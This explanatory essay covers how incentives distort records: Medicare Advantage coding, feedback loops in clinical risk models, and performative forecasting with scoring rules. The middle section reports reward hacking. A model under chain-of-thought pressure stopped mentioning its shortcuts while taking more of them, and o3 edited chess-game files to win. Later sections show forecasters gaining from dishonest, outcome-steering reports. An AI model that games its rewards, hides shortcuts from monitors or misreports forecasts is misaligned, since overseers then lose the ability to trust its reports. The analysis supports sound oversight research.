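where B is the payment for an average person, s is the risk score and c is what the insurer spends on care and administration. This is payment on estimated risk, as in the shop example, except that the insurer also pays the actual costs. It can earn more by lowering c, by attracting people whose c is low for their score, or by raising s.

Without the adjustment, an insurer would lose money on almost everyone with heart failure and would try to avoid them. But the insurer collects and submits the diagnosis codes, so it helps create the record that determines how much it is paid.

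KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) describes a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, whose plan receives $12,000 for an average person. With those two conditions on record, the plan gets $10,943 a year for him. If it reviews his medical notes and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, it gets $12,911, which is 18% more, even if his care doesn't change.

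Extra diagnoses can make a plan's payment less accurate even when they are true and no fraud is involved. The government estimates the cost of each condition using data from traditional Medicare, where doctors need to record only the diagnoses that support the treatment they provide. If a plan records conditions more thoroughly than those doctors do, its patients will look sicker than equally ill people in traditional Medicare.

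An insurer can select profitable customers without turning anyone away. If two people have the same risk score, the insurer might receive $12,000 for each, even though one dislikes doctors and costs $9,000 while the other sees several specialists and costs $14,000. A plan with a short list of approved specialists will appeal more to the first person, and the insurer makes $3,000 by enrolling that person instead of losing $2,000 on the other.

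### What selection and coding cost Medicare

MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that the government will spend 14% ($76 billion) more on members of private Medicare plans in 2026 than it would have spent on them in traditional Medicare. Selection accounts for about 11 percentage points ($57 billion) and more intensive coding for about 4 ($22 billion). These add up to $79 billion rather than $76 billion because MedPAC estimates that, without them, private plans would have cost Medicare about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare.

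The $3 billion measures payments, not the value of everything insurers do to keep people healthy or avoid waste. Payments also depend on quality bonuses and on spending limits that the government sets above traditional Medicare's costs in many areas. MedPAC says that some people use less care than their health would suggest, and that it often can't separate the causes of selection or of higher coding, so the $57 billion doesn't show that insurers deliberately chose cheap patients.

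Other evidence shows insurers' influence on coding more directly. KFF found that insurers review medical notes, sometimes with AI tools, to add diagnoses that don't appear on any record of a visit. These additions raised payments for one in six members. Insurers also reward members for completing health questionnaires, and can submit the conditions these reveal, even if they go untreated that year.

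Medicare's main recent response was a new version of the risk model, V28, which it phased in between 2024 and 2026. V28 uses newer data and changes how the score treats conditions that private plans had recorded unusually often. For example, it narrows the category of vascular disease, so many vascular codes no longer raise the payment. This reduces the profit from adding codes, rather than raising the risk of submitting false ones as an audit does.

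MedPAC estimates that V28 reduced the coding difference by 2.9 percentage points in each year of the phase-in. Members' scores were about 14% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2024, and MedPAC projects that they will be about 10% higher in 2026. The law requires a cut of at least 5.9% to every score, which leaves a difference of about 4%. MedPAC's estimate of total extra spending fell from 20% for 2025 to 14%, partly because of V28 and partly because newer data showed that scores had been rising more slowly than expected.

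The uniform cut is crude because insurers differ so much in how intensively they code. A plan that coded like traditional Medicare would receive 5.9% too little, while one that coded 20% more intensively would still receive about 13% too much. In 2024, eight insurers averaged more than 20% extra coding, and 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was too small to offset the cut. The cut gives careful insurers with such plans a reason to start looking for more diagnoses.

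Industry representatives warn that lower payments will mean fewer benefits or higher charges for members, but this doesn't show that the estimates are wrong. The warning is partly justified because the extra money helps pay for dental care and glasses. However, KFF cites an analysis of V28's first two years, which found that insurers passed on only 17% to 24% of the expected reduction to members. People in traditional Medicare also help pay for those benefits without receiving them. MedPAC estimates the cost at about $175 a year for each person who pays the standard Medicare premium.

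An insurer disputing the coding estimate itself could cite staff at the agency that runs Medicare, who calculated that coding would have raised payments by only 1.5% to 2% if V28 had applied in 2022. KFF considers this compatible with MedPAC's 4%, because the estimates are for different years and coding tends to become more intensive over time. The amount is uncertain, but both estimates find that coding raises payments even after the correction.

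From 2027, Medicare will also ignore diagnoses from note reviews that aren't linked to a visit. The agency expects this to lower payments by 1.5%. KFF warns that the saving could be smaller if insurers put more effort into linking their reviews to visits.

### When training penalises an AI system's reports

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. One common problem is the *shortcut*, or reward hack, where the model earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. If the model describes this plan in its reasoning, developers have a record of the shortcut, which the score alone would not reveal.

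Google analysed a small training run in which the grader could see the model's written reasoning and the training acted on that reasoning directly. When a grader marks down the shortcuts it reads about, a model can improve its score by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. It can do the second without solving the task.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the model openly discussed shortcuts less often during the run, with the frequency of words associated with them falling by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

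If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem grew.

Google also found that in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that this pressure caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway. The affected run was also small and didn't produce a released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

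The result resembles what happens when an employer's premium rises with every claim. A penalty that depends on a report directly discourages reporting, and it discourages the conduct only if the conduct is hard to avoid reporting. An employer who hides a claim usually does so knowingly, but training can make a model less likely to mention a shortcut without any plan to deceive, by favouring answers that omit it.

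An AI system can also alter the evidence directly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, but in 88% of its runs it hacked the game's software, for instance by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. An older model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

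The experiment made it practically impossible for the model to succeed honestly, so editing the record was one of the few ways to follow its instructions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would cheat on a task it could do. It does suggest that developers should worry most about altered records when they give a system a target it can't meet, just as an employer with no affordable way to prevent injuries has the most to gain from hiding them.

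Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. How reassuring this is depends on how the testers detect cheating. Fewer altered files and faked solutions would be good evidence of better behaviour, but fewer admissions could mean only that the models had stopped mentioning their cheating.

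## How successful prevention removes the evidence of risk

Even a complete and honest record can make a danger look smaller than it is. If someone sees the danger coming and prevents the harm, the record shows a case where nothing went wrong. Anyone who judges the risk from such cases will underestimate it.

### From 40% to 10% and back

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients who each have a 40% chance of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, unless doctors treat them early. A model trained on earlier, untreated patients estimates this risk correctly and alerts doctors to any patient whose risk is above 20%. The doctors treat all 100, which cuts the risk to 10%, so about 10 patients go into shock instead of 40.

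The hospital then retrains the model on these 100 patients. For them, a 40% forecast has an average Brier penalty of 0.18 and a 10% forecast has 0.09, so training moves the forecast to 10%. That is below the threshold, so the warnings stop, and about 40 of the next 100 patients go into shock. Retraining on those patients brings back the 40% forecast and the warnings, and the cycle repeats. Over two rounds, 50 patients go into shock, compared with 20 if the hospital had kept the original model.

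The hospital's records are correct, but it mistakenly uses the risk with treatment to decide who needs treatment. Keeping the old data only delays the problem. If the hospital pools the treated patients with 100 earlier untreated ones, the estimated risk falls to 25%, which still triggers a warning. After another 100 treated patients, the estimate falls to 20% and the warnings stop.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

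In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. One of its methods produced readable rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern was real. Doctors usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions would have sent some of its most vulnerable patients home.

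The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (*AUC* is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected it, but they couldn't see what similar patterns the networks contained. So they chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma by hand.

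Caruana and colleagues later used the records of 14,199 patients to train a newer type of model, which people can also inspect and edit. It learned the same asthma pattern and also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. The researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains those results as well. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care.

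Whether the asthma estimate is wrong depends on what it is used for. Caruana's slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) describe the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but unsafe for treatment decisions. An insurer forecasting its claims needs to know patients' risk given the care they will receive. But if the insurer used the same forecast to decide whose intensive care to pay for, it could take away the care that had made the forecast accurate.

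### Why a successful model seems to get worse

The asthma pattern came from doctors' judgement, before any model was in use. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh point out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019) that a model can have the same effect on its own data. The better the model and the treatments it prompts, the faster its accuracy appears to decline. In the septic shock example, a reviewer who compared the forecast of 40% with the observed 10% would conclude that the model exaggerated the risk fourfold.

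In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn that when prevention makes a model's predictions look wrong, doctors may lose trust in the model even though it is saving lives. They suggest measuring how often clinicians follow its recommendations. If clinicians nearly always do, apparently poor accuracy may be a sign that prevention is working.

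Hospitals often respond to falling accuracy by retraining the model, which can make it worse. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues based on 130,000 critical care admissions. According to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, a single retraining cut the specificity of a mortality model by 9% to 39% when the model was still set to catch 90% of deaths. Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly does not flag, so the retrained model would have raised many more false alarms.

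Using one model can also make the data less useful for building others. In a simulation by Vaid and colleagues, a new model for predicting deaths had 8% to 15% lower specificity when it was built after a kidney-injury model had been in use. Doctors who prevent kidney damage also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed it, so the records no longer show how dangerous the patients' original condition was. The simulation shows that this effect can be large, but not how large it usually is in real hospitals.

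### When accuracy improves because patients do worse

A harmful model can look better after a hospital starts using it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital uses tumour growth to predict who will survive for six months, and continues treating only the patients with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours therefore lose the treatment, although they are the ones it would have helped, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

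Suppose 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months, with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The new policy leads to 20 more deaths within six months, all among patients for whom the model had predicted poor survival, so the model's AUC rises.

The table compares this with the septic shock example, adding 100 low-risk patients who have a 10% risk and get no treatment.

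| What the hospital does with the forecast | Bad outcomes among 200 patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Starts treating patients at high risk of septic shock | 50 → 20 | 0.70 → 0.50 |
| Stops radiotherapy for patients with poor prospects | 100 → 120 | 0.60 → 0.71 |

The model that helped doctors prevent 30 cases of shock now does no better than guessing, because both groups have the same risk once doctors treat the first group. AUC measures how well a model separates patients with good outcomes from patients with bad ones. Doctors can raise it by helping patients who already had good prospects or by abandoning those who had bad ones.

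Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model's AUC cannot fall after doctors start using it. Before they have the model, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same, and treatment never lowers the chance of survival for the group above the threshold or the group below it. If doctors used to treat everyone, the new policy does harm whenever the group that loses treatment would have benefited from it. But a policy that helps patients can produce the same rise in AUC if doctors used to treat no one.

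The proof covers a simple case in which one yes-or-no characteristic divides the patients, so it doesn't show how often real models cause this kind of harm. But in van Amsterdam and colleagues' numerical experiments, harmful policies could raise AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

Another common test is *calibration*, meaning that about 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. In the same simple setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it has not changed outcomes. If 40% was correct before and is still correct, either doctors treated those patients as they always had or the change in treatment had no effect.

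Retraining a model can make a harmful policy harder to detect. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts that a transplant patient with severe lung failure has a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves ECMO for patients whose predicted chance is above 10%. Patients like this one stop receiving ECMO and die, so a model retrained on their outcomes predicts a 0% chance. Even if better machines could now save such patients, the hospital would have no data showing it.

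### Changing people while learning from them

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove limits on how wrong a model can be when people react to its predictions. Suppose a developer trains a model on n people, and the predictions change the data of at most m of them in each round. The limit on the model's extra error, compared with the best available model for the original population, has the form

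(terms that shrink as n grows) + C(m/n)^(1/p).

Here p is at least 1 and depends on how the proof measures the difference between two sets of data. C doesn't depend on n or m, but it grows with repeated retraining. Collecting more data reduces the first part, but it reduces the second only if the share of people affected also falls. A job centre that uses predictions to help a larger share of its clients therefore gets a weaker guarantee about how well its model will work for new clients.

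Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German records of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs. Within two weeks, the data had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. With 95% confidence, the model's error on new people would be at most 0.3 higher than its error on the training data, on a scale where always answering 50% scores about 0.69. The 3% whose data had changed accounted for 0.29 of that 0.3. The 0.3 is an upper limit, so the actual extra error could be much smaller.

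The theory also suggests keeping the original model. Among successive retrained versions, the first has the tightest guarantee, and the later data are more useful for estimating how strongly people react. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* reports that Scotland used its risk score from 2013 to 2023 without updating it. In tests on later years, a fixed version of the replacement stayed accurate. But doctors weren't yet acting on the replacement's scores, so the tests couldn't show how preventing admissions would affect its accuracy.

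Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens if developers keep retraining anyway. In his basic model, the average outcome is s + βf, where f is the current forecast, s is the part that doesn't depend on the forecast, and β measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. If predictions cause what they predict, β is positive, and if they lead people to prevent it, β is negative. Developers can also add a penalty δ that pulls forecasts towards zero. Retraining then gives a new forecast of

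(s + βf)/(1 + δ).

Hardt proves that the forecasts settle from any starting point only if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. The septic shock example has no penalty and a β of −1, so the forecast swings between 40% and 10% indefinitely.

Suppose instead that the share of patients the hospital treats is proportional to the forecast: everyone at 40%, half at 20% and no one at zero. Then s is 0.4 and β is −0.75. Retraining moves the forecast from 40% to 10%, then to 32.5%, and eventually to about 23%. At that point the forecast is accurate and stable, but of every 100 patients, 43 go untreated and 23 go into shock. Only 10 would go into shock if doctors treated everyone.

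Hardt also shows how to recover s from three successive models. The forecast fell by 30 points between the first and second models, then rose by 22.5 between the second and third. Dividing 22.5 by −30 gives the β of −0.75, so the untreated risk, s, is 10 + 0.75 × 40, or 40%. This works here only because the second model's low forecast left three-quarters of the patients untreated, which meant the hospital unintentionally ran an experiment on them. The calculation also fails if the patients or treatments change between rounds.

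He concludes more broadly that retraining preserves the ranking of cases but not the actual numbers. But the ranking can change too if prevention works better for some patients than for others, which matters even to a hospital that only needs to know whom to treat first. With no penalty, a group with an untreated risk of 40% and a β of −0.9 settles at 21%, while a group with an untreated risk of 30% and a β of −0.2 settles at 25%. The group with the higher untreated risk now looks safer, as the asthma patients did. Hardt's result for arbitrarily strong feedback, which relies on rescaling the model after each round, doesn't apply here because it assumes that β isn't negative.

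### Finding out what would have happened

The easiest remedy is to record who received a warning, whether anyone acted on it and what they did. The hospital could then label its 10% as the risk with treatment. This takes staff time, and some actions will still go unrecorded. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* notes that people with asthma probably also sought help sooner, which a list of hospital treatments wouldn't include. And if doctors treat every patient who gets a warning, even complete records won't show what happens to those patients without treatment.

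The hospital can also estimate the untreated risk. If earlier trials found that treatment prevents three-quarters of cases, an observed risk of 10% implies an untreated risk of 40%. But if treatment actually prevents only half of cases, the untreated risk is 20%, so the hospital needs an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect.

That effect is hard to estimate from ordinary records. Suppose doctors treat 80 of the 100 patients and leave 20 who look healthier. Without treatment, the risk would be 45% for the first group and 20% for the second, and treatment cuts the first group's risk to about 11%. Someone comparing the treated group's 11% with the untreated group's 20% would conclude that treatment prevents less than half of cases, when it prevents three-quarters. Balcarcel and colleagues describe methods that adjust for such differences, but with ordinary records these methods rely on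 the strong assumption that the data include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome.

A random comparison group avoids that assumption. With 1,000 patients a year, the hospital could leave 100 untreated, chosen at random, and estimate their risk to within about 10 percentage points. About 30 more of them would go into shock than if doctors had treated them. Leaving only 25 untreated would reduce the extra cases to seven or eight, but the estimate could then be off by 19 points. Halving the uncertainty requires four times as many untreated patients, which causes four times as much harm.

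Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers instead, so that only some can use the model. This is easier to justify because doctors without the model still treat patients they judge to be in danger. Such a trial measures the benefit of having the model, but not the risk without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that these trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced is cheaper, but other changes in care can easily distort the result.

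### When withholding help is unacceptable

Caruana and colleagues say that it usually isn't ethical to randomise patients' care just to get unbiased data. No hospital should send home randomly chosen pneumonia patients with asthma to find out how many would die. More generally, it seems unacceptable to withhold help when there is enough for everyone and good evidence that it prevents serious harm. The septic shock treatment meets both conditions, so the hospital would have to rely on older data, earlier trials or a comparison of patients just above and below the warning threshold. The hospital would learn little from that comparison about patients far from the threshold.

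Withholding help from a random group is easier to justify when experts disagree about whether the help works, or when the possible harm is small and reversible and people have agreed to take part. Scarcity can also justify it. If a job centre has 50 training places for 100 equally suitable people, half will miss out anyway, and choosing by lottery produces evidence without reducing the number of people trained.

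### AI systems that report few incidents

Vaid argues that the hospital simulation's findings apply to predictive models in general. Suppose a payments company uses an AI system to review changes to its software. In a year the system blocks 400 changes, and the company has two outages. The blocked changes may have been mostly harmless, or the system may have prevented dozens of failures, and the company can't tell which from the number of outages. It might decide it no longer needs the reviews, or it might retrain the system on the year's outages and so train it to classify risky-looking changes as safe.

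The system's own count of prevented outages wouldn't be enough evidence, especially if its reward depends on that count. But unlike a hospital, the company can pick 50 of the blocked changes at random and run them in an isolated copy of its software, where a failure hurts no customers. If five of them cause outages, the system probably prevented about 40 over the year, although with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 87.

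This takes engineers' time, and a copy without real customers may miss some failures. It also wouldn't work for an AI system that prevents harm by persuading people, because nobody can rerun a conversation with the same person to see what they would otherwise have done. Still, the method gives the company a much better basis for deciding whether to switch the system off. The company can reasonably expect two outages a year if it keeps the system and about 42 if it doesn't, minus any that its engineers would have caught themselves.

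## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

The septic shock warnings changed outcomes because doctors treated the patients. A forecaster with no budget, email account or other means of acting can still affect thousands of strangers by publishing a number that people act on. A prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts is called a *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

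A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In the summer of 2014, a widely reported forecast put Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody intervened. According to a later account quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, this forecast helped trigger the international response that avoided the worst case.

### The Predict-O-Matic

The same article summarises *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by the AI researcher Abram Demski about a forecasting system whose makers wanted only accuracy. Share prices rise when the system predicts a rise, and many people vote according to its predictions. If several forecasts would each come true once published, a system rewarded for accuracy has a reason to choose the one with the most predictable outcome. The narrator imagines a boot stamping on a human face forever as "a nice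 reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

The Predict-O-Matic is scored on accuracy, like the predictor in the shop example. That predictor had to spend money to delay the paperwork, while the Predict-O-Matic only has to print a different number to influence the outcome. But it can't bring about every outcome, because its influence depends on what people do when they believe its forecast.

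### A forecast of a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe people's reaction with a function f. The forecaster reports a probability p, people respond, and the true probability becomes f(p). The forecaster's expected score is

S(p, f(p)),

where p is the report and f(p) is the probability that determines how the report scores. In the usual theory the true probability stays the same whatever the forecaster reports, so honesty is best. Here, changing the report changes both.

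A report p is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after people react to it. Oesterheld and colleagues use this as their standard of honesty. At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous, i.e. if a tiny change in the report never makes the true probability jump.

Their example is a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

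f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last part is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so those are the three honest forecasts. The table gives the expected Brier penalty for these and some other reports.

| Report | True chance of a run after the report | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.079 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0.240 |
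| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.090 |
| 95% | 92.8% | 0.068 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% receive the same penalty. The depositors would much prefer 10%, but an accuracy score gives no credit for the bank's survival.

If the system can also report dishonestly, it does best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true chance almost 95%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which developers use to train language models to predict text, the best report is about 97%, which makes the true chance about 94%.

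The most accurate report can also be one that leads to the bank's survival. If the middle fixed point were at 40% instead of 60%, the table would be reversed. The best report would be 0%, and the bank would survive about 95% of the time. Which report is best therefore depends on a detail of how readers respond, which the newspaper probably doesn't know.

Election polls raise the same problem. *Real-Life Examples* quotes an older paper showing that a pollster can always find a prediction that comes true after publication without changing the winner. But there may be other predictions that also come true and do change the winner.

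### Why the best report is usually dishonest

As before, the expected Brier penalty is the squared error in the report plus the unpredictability of the outcome:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

Suppose the forecaster shifts its report slightly away from an honest one. The penalty for the error is proportional to the square of the shift, so it is tiny. The change in the outcome's predictability is proportional to the shift itself, so it affects the score more. Shifting the report in one of the two directions will therefore usually improve the forecaster's expected score.

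In the bank example, lowering the report from 10% to 5% adds 0.0012 to the penalty for error but takes 0.0122 off the penalty for unpredictability, so the total penalty falls. An honest report can minimize the total penalty only if it is exactly 50%, where unpredictability is highest, or if a small change in the report has no effect on the outcome.

Let f′(p) be the slope of f, the number of percentage points by which the true probability moves when the report moves by one. If the best report lies strictly between 0% and 100%, it satisfies

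p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

The error is the slope multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. When outcomes move towards the forecast, the forecaster exaggerates by reporting a probability too far from 50%. If the honest answer is 30% and the slope is 0.2, the best report is about 23%, which makes the true probability about 29%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general limit on the error of the best report:

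‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ L_f L_G / γ.

The left side is the distance between the reported and true probabilities. L_f is the greatest influence a report can have, L_G measures how fast the expected score of an honest report can change, and γ measures how sharply the rule penalises misreporting. For a yes-or-no question, the error is at most half the largest slope under the Brier score and at most about 0.22 times the largest slope under the logarithmic rule.

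Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest report can score better than the honest one even when there is only one honest answer (one fixed point) and the world dampens the forecaster's influence. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, if f is a smooth function drawn at random, the probability is zero that the best report is both honest and strictly between the extremes.

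The gain from a large misreport can be very small. If the slope is 0.5 and the honest answer is 49%, reporting 0% gives the lowest expected penalty, although the true probability is then 24.5%. The penalty falls only from 0.2499 to 0.245. A system learning from a few hundred noisy outcomes might never detect the difference, but one that did would report 0% and badly mislead its readers.

To see how common large errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using randomly generated linear functions for f. In the 948 runs that finished, the average error was 0.100, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of runs it was above 0.138, or about 10 points. The position of the honest answer predicted the error slightly better than the strength of the forecaster's influence did. The simulations suggest that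 the problem isn't confined to contrived examples, but random functions aren't evidence of how newspaper readers behave.

### Yes-or-no questions are easier to fix

For a yes-or-no question, the principal can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a suitable scoring rule. One way is to make the stakes grow in proportion to e^(Kp), where p is the reported probability. The error is then at most the largest slope divided by K.

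The drawback is that the rule penalizes misreports very unevenly. K has to be 50 to keep the error within 1 percentage point when the slope can reach 0.5. A small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is a half. An AI system trained this way might learn very little about events with a probability near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has a similar imbalance.

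Such a rule also favours one honest forecast over another. If the stakes rise with the forecast chance of a run, the system has an incentive to forecast 90% rather than 10%. Making the stakes rise as the forecast falls reverses that incentive. A principal who knows which outcome is better could choose between the two rules to help the depositors.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the principal likes. Suppose the bank might suffer a run, be bought by a rival or carry on as before. Many honest forecasts then have the same expected score, and the forecaster can shift its report from one towards another and lose little expected score. If readers react in a way that moves the true probabilities towards ones with a higher expected score, the forecaster gains. When the forecast's influence on the outcome is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee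 grows at least in proportion to that influence.

### Paying a salary and auditing the forecast

Another approach is to punish misreporting directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models a forecaster who may have to pay a fine after an audit. The further the report is from the original probability, the more likely the audit is to detect the misreporting.

Adding a fine to a proper scoring rule reduces misreporting but doesn't eliminate it. In the earlier example, where the honest answer is 30% and the slope is 0.2, the best report without audits is about 23%. If the chance of getting caught is the square of the misreport, someone who reports 23% gets caught about once in 225 times. Even a fine five times the largest possible Brier penalty still leaves the best report at 29.3%. Chan proves that in this model the forecaster always gains from some misreporting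 unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed salary, minus any fines, instead of paying for accuracy. The forecaster then earns nothing extra by making the outcome more predictable, and does best by reporting honestly to avoid fines.

This penalty requires an auditor who can tell how far the report is from the original probability, but an auditor who knew that probability wouldn't need the forecaster. For a human expert, internal documents might show that the published number differed from the one the expert believed. Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A developer could subtract one during training, but would still need a way to find out what the system had estimated.

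An honest forecaster also has to choose which probability to report. Chan's standard is the probability before anyone reacts to the forecast. In another of his models, confident forecasts make an event less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks assured. If the original chance of victory is 90%, publishing that figure lowers the chance to about 64%, so the forecast that is honest by Chan's standard is badly wrong about the election. But the risk before anyone reacts is what the hospital needed to know when it was deciding whom to treat for septic shock.

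### Forecasting what happens under each decision

Sometimes no single forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a simplified example in which a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. The example assumes that many cases always occur without distancing and never occur with it. The actual chance of many cases is therefore 0% after a forecast above 50%, and 100% after a forecast of 50% or less.

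A conditional forecast solves this by giving one probability for each decision: 100% without distancing and 0% with it. Both are correct whatever the government does. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

That condition often fails. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a lender could forecast the risk of default at each interest rate, which would account for the effect of the rate itself. But borrowers who know about the model may change their payment habits to look safer, and those changes would still affect the forecasts' accuracy. Similarly, a newspaper could forecast the chance of a bank run with and without a government guarantee, but its readers might still withdraw their money after seeing either forecast.

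An ordinary accuracy score may not encourage a correct conditional forecast, even when one exists. Suppose a driver has a 50% chance of arriving on time by Route A and 25% by Route B, and takes whichever route has the better forecast. An honest forecaster sends the driver along Route A and expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives Route A a 20% chance and forecasts Route B correctly, the driver takes Route B and the expected penalty falls to 0.1875. The false forecast for Route A is never tested because the driver doesn't take that route, and the driver's chance of being late rises from 50% to 75%.

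One remedy, which the shop's owner could also have used, is to reward the forecaster mainly for how much the principal benefits and add a small bonus for accuracy. Another is to score only the error, (p − f(p))², and leave out the unpredictability of the outcome. Falsely reporting that a bank run is certain would then carry a penalty of 0.0029, while the three honest reports would carry none. The forecaster would have no reason to exaggerate, but it would also have no reason to prefer that the bank survive.

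Estimating this error takes repeated cases. If the forecaster reports a probability r and the event happens in a share s of n cases, an unbiased estimate of the squared error is

(s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

Suppose the forecast for Route B is 25% and the driver arrives on time on 7 of 20 mornings, or 35%. The estimate is about −0.002, so the difference between the two percentages could easily be luck. This method suits a daily commute because the trip is repeated many times, but a bank may suffer only one run.

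### Searching for influence or drifting into it

A system can end up making self-fulfilling forecasts without searching for them. A distinction from Perdomo and colleagues helps explain how. A *performatively optimal* model has the best score once its effect on the world is counted. A *performatively stable* model has the best score on the outcomes it produces when those outcomes are treated as fixed, so retraining on them would leave it unchanged.

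In the bank example, the optimal report under the Brier score is 100%, but only the honest reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are stable. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin that is more likely to land heads when the model forecasts a higher chance of heads. With one choice of numbers, the stable forecast is 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the true chance is then only 77%.

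Retraining tends to lead to stable forecasts. A later overview, *Performative Prediction* (2023), gives a condition under which it always reaches the same stable forecast. For a single probability under the Brier score, the slope of f must stay below 1 in absolute value, which is the same as Hardt's condition without a penalty. The bank example breaks this condition because the slope is about 1.2 at 60%.

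If a newspaper there repeatedly replaces its forecast with the rate of bank runs that the last forecast produced, its forecasts will move towards 10% if the first was below 60%, and towards 90% if it was above. Two newspapers with identical readers could therefore start at 55% and 65% and end up near 10% and 90%. The one that reaches 90% will look accurate, since nine out of ten banks given that forecast do suffer runs. King and Mertens observe that self-fulfilling prophecies "prompt no error signals", so the newspaper's own results would give it no reason to reconsider.

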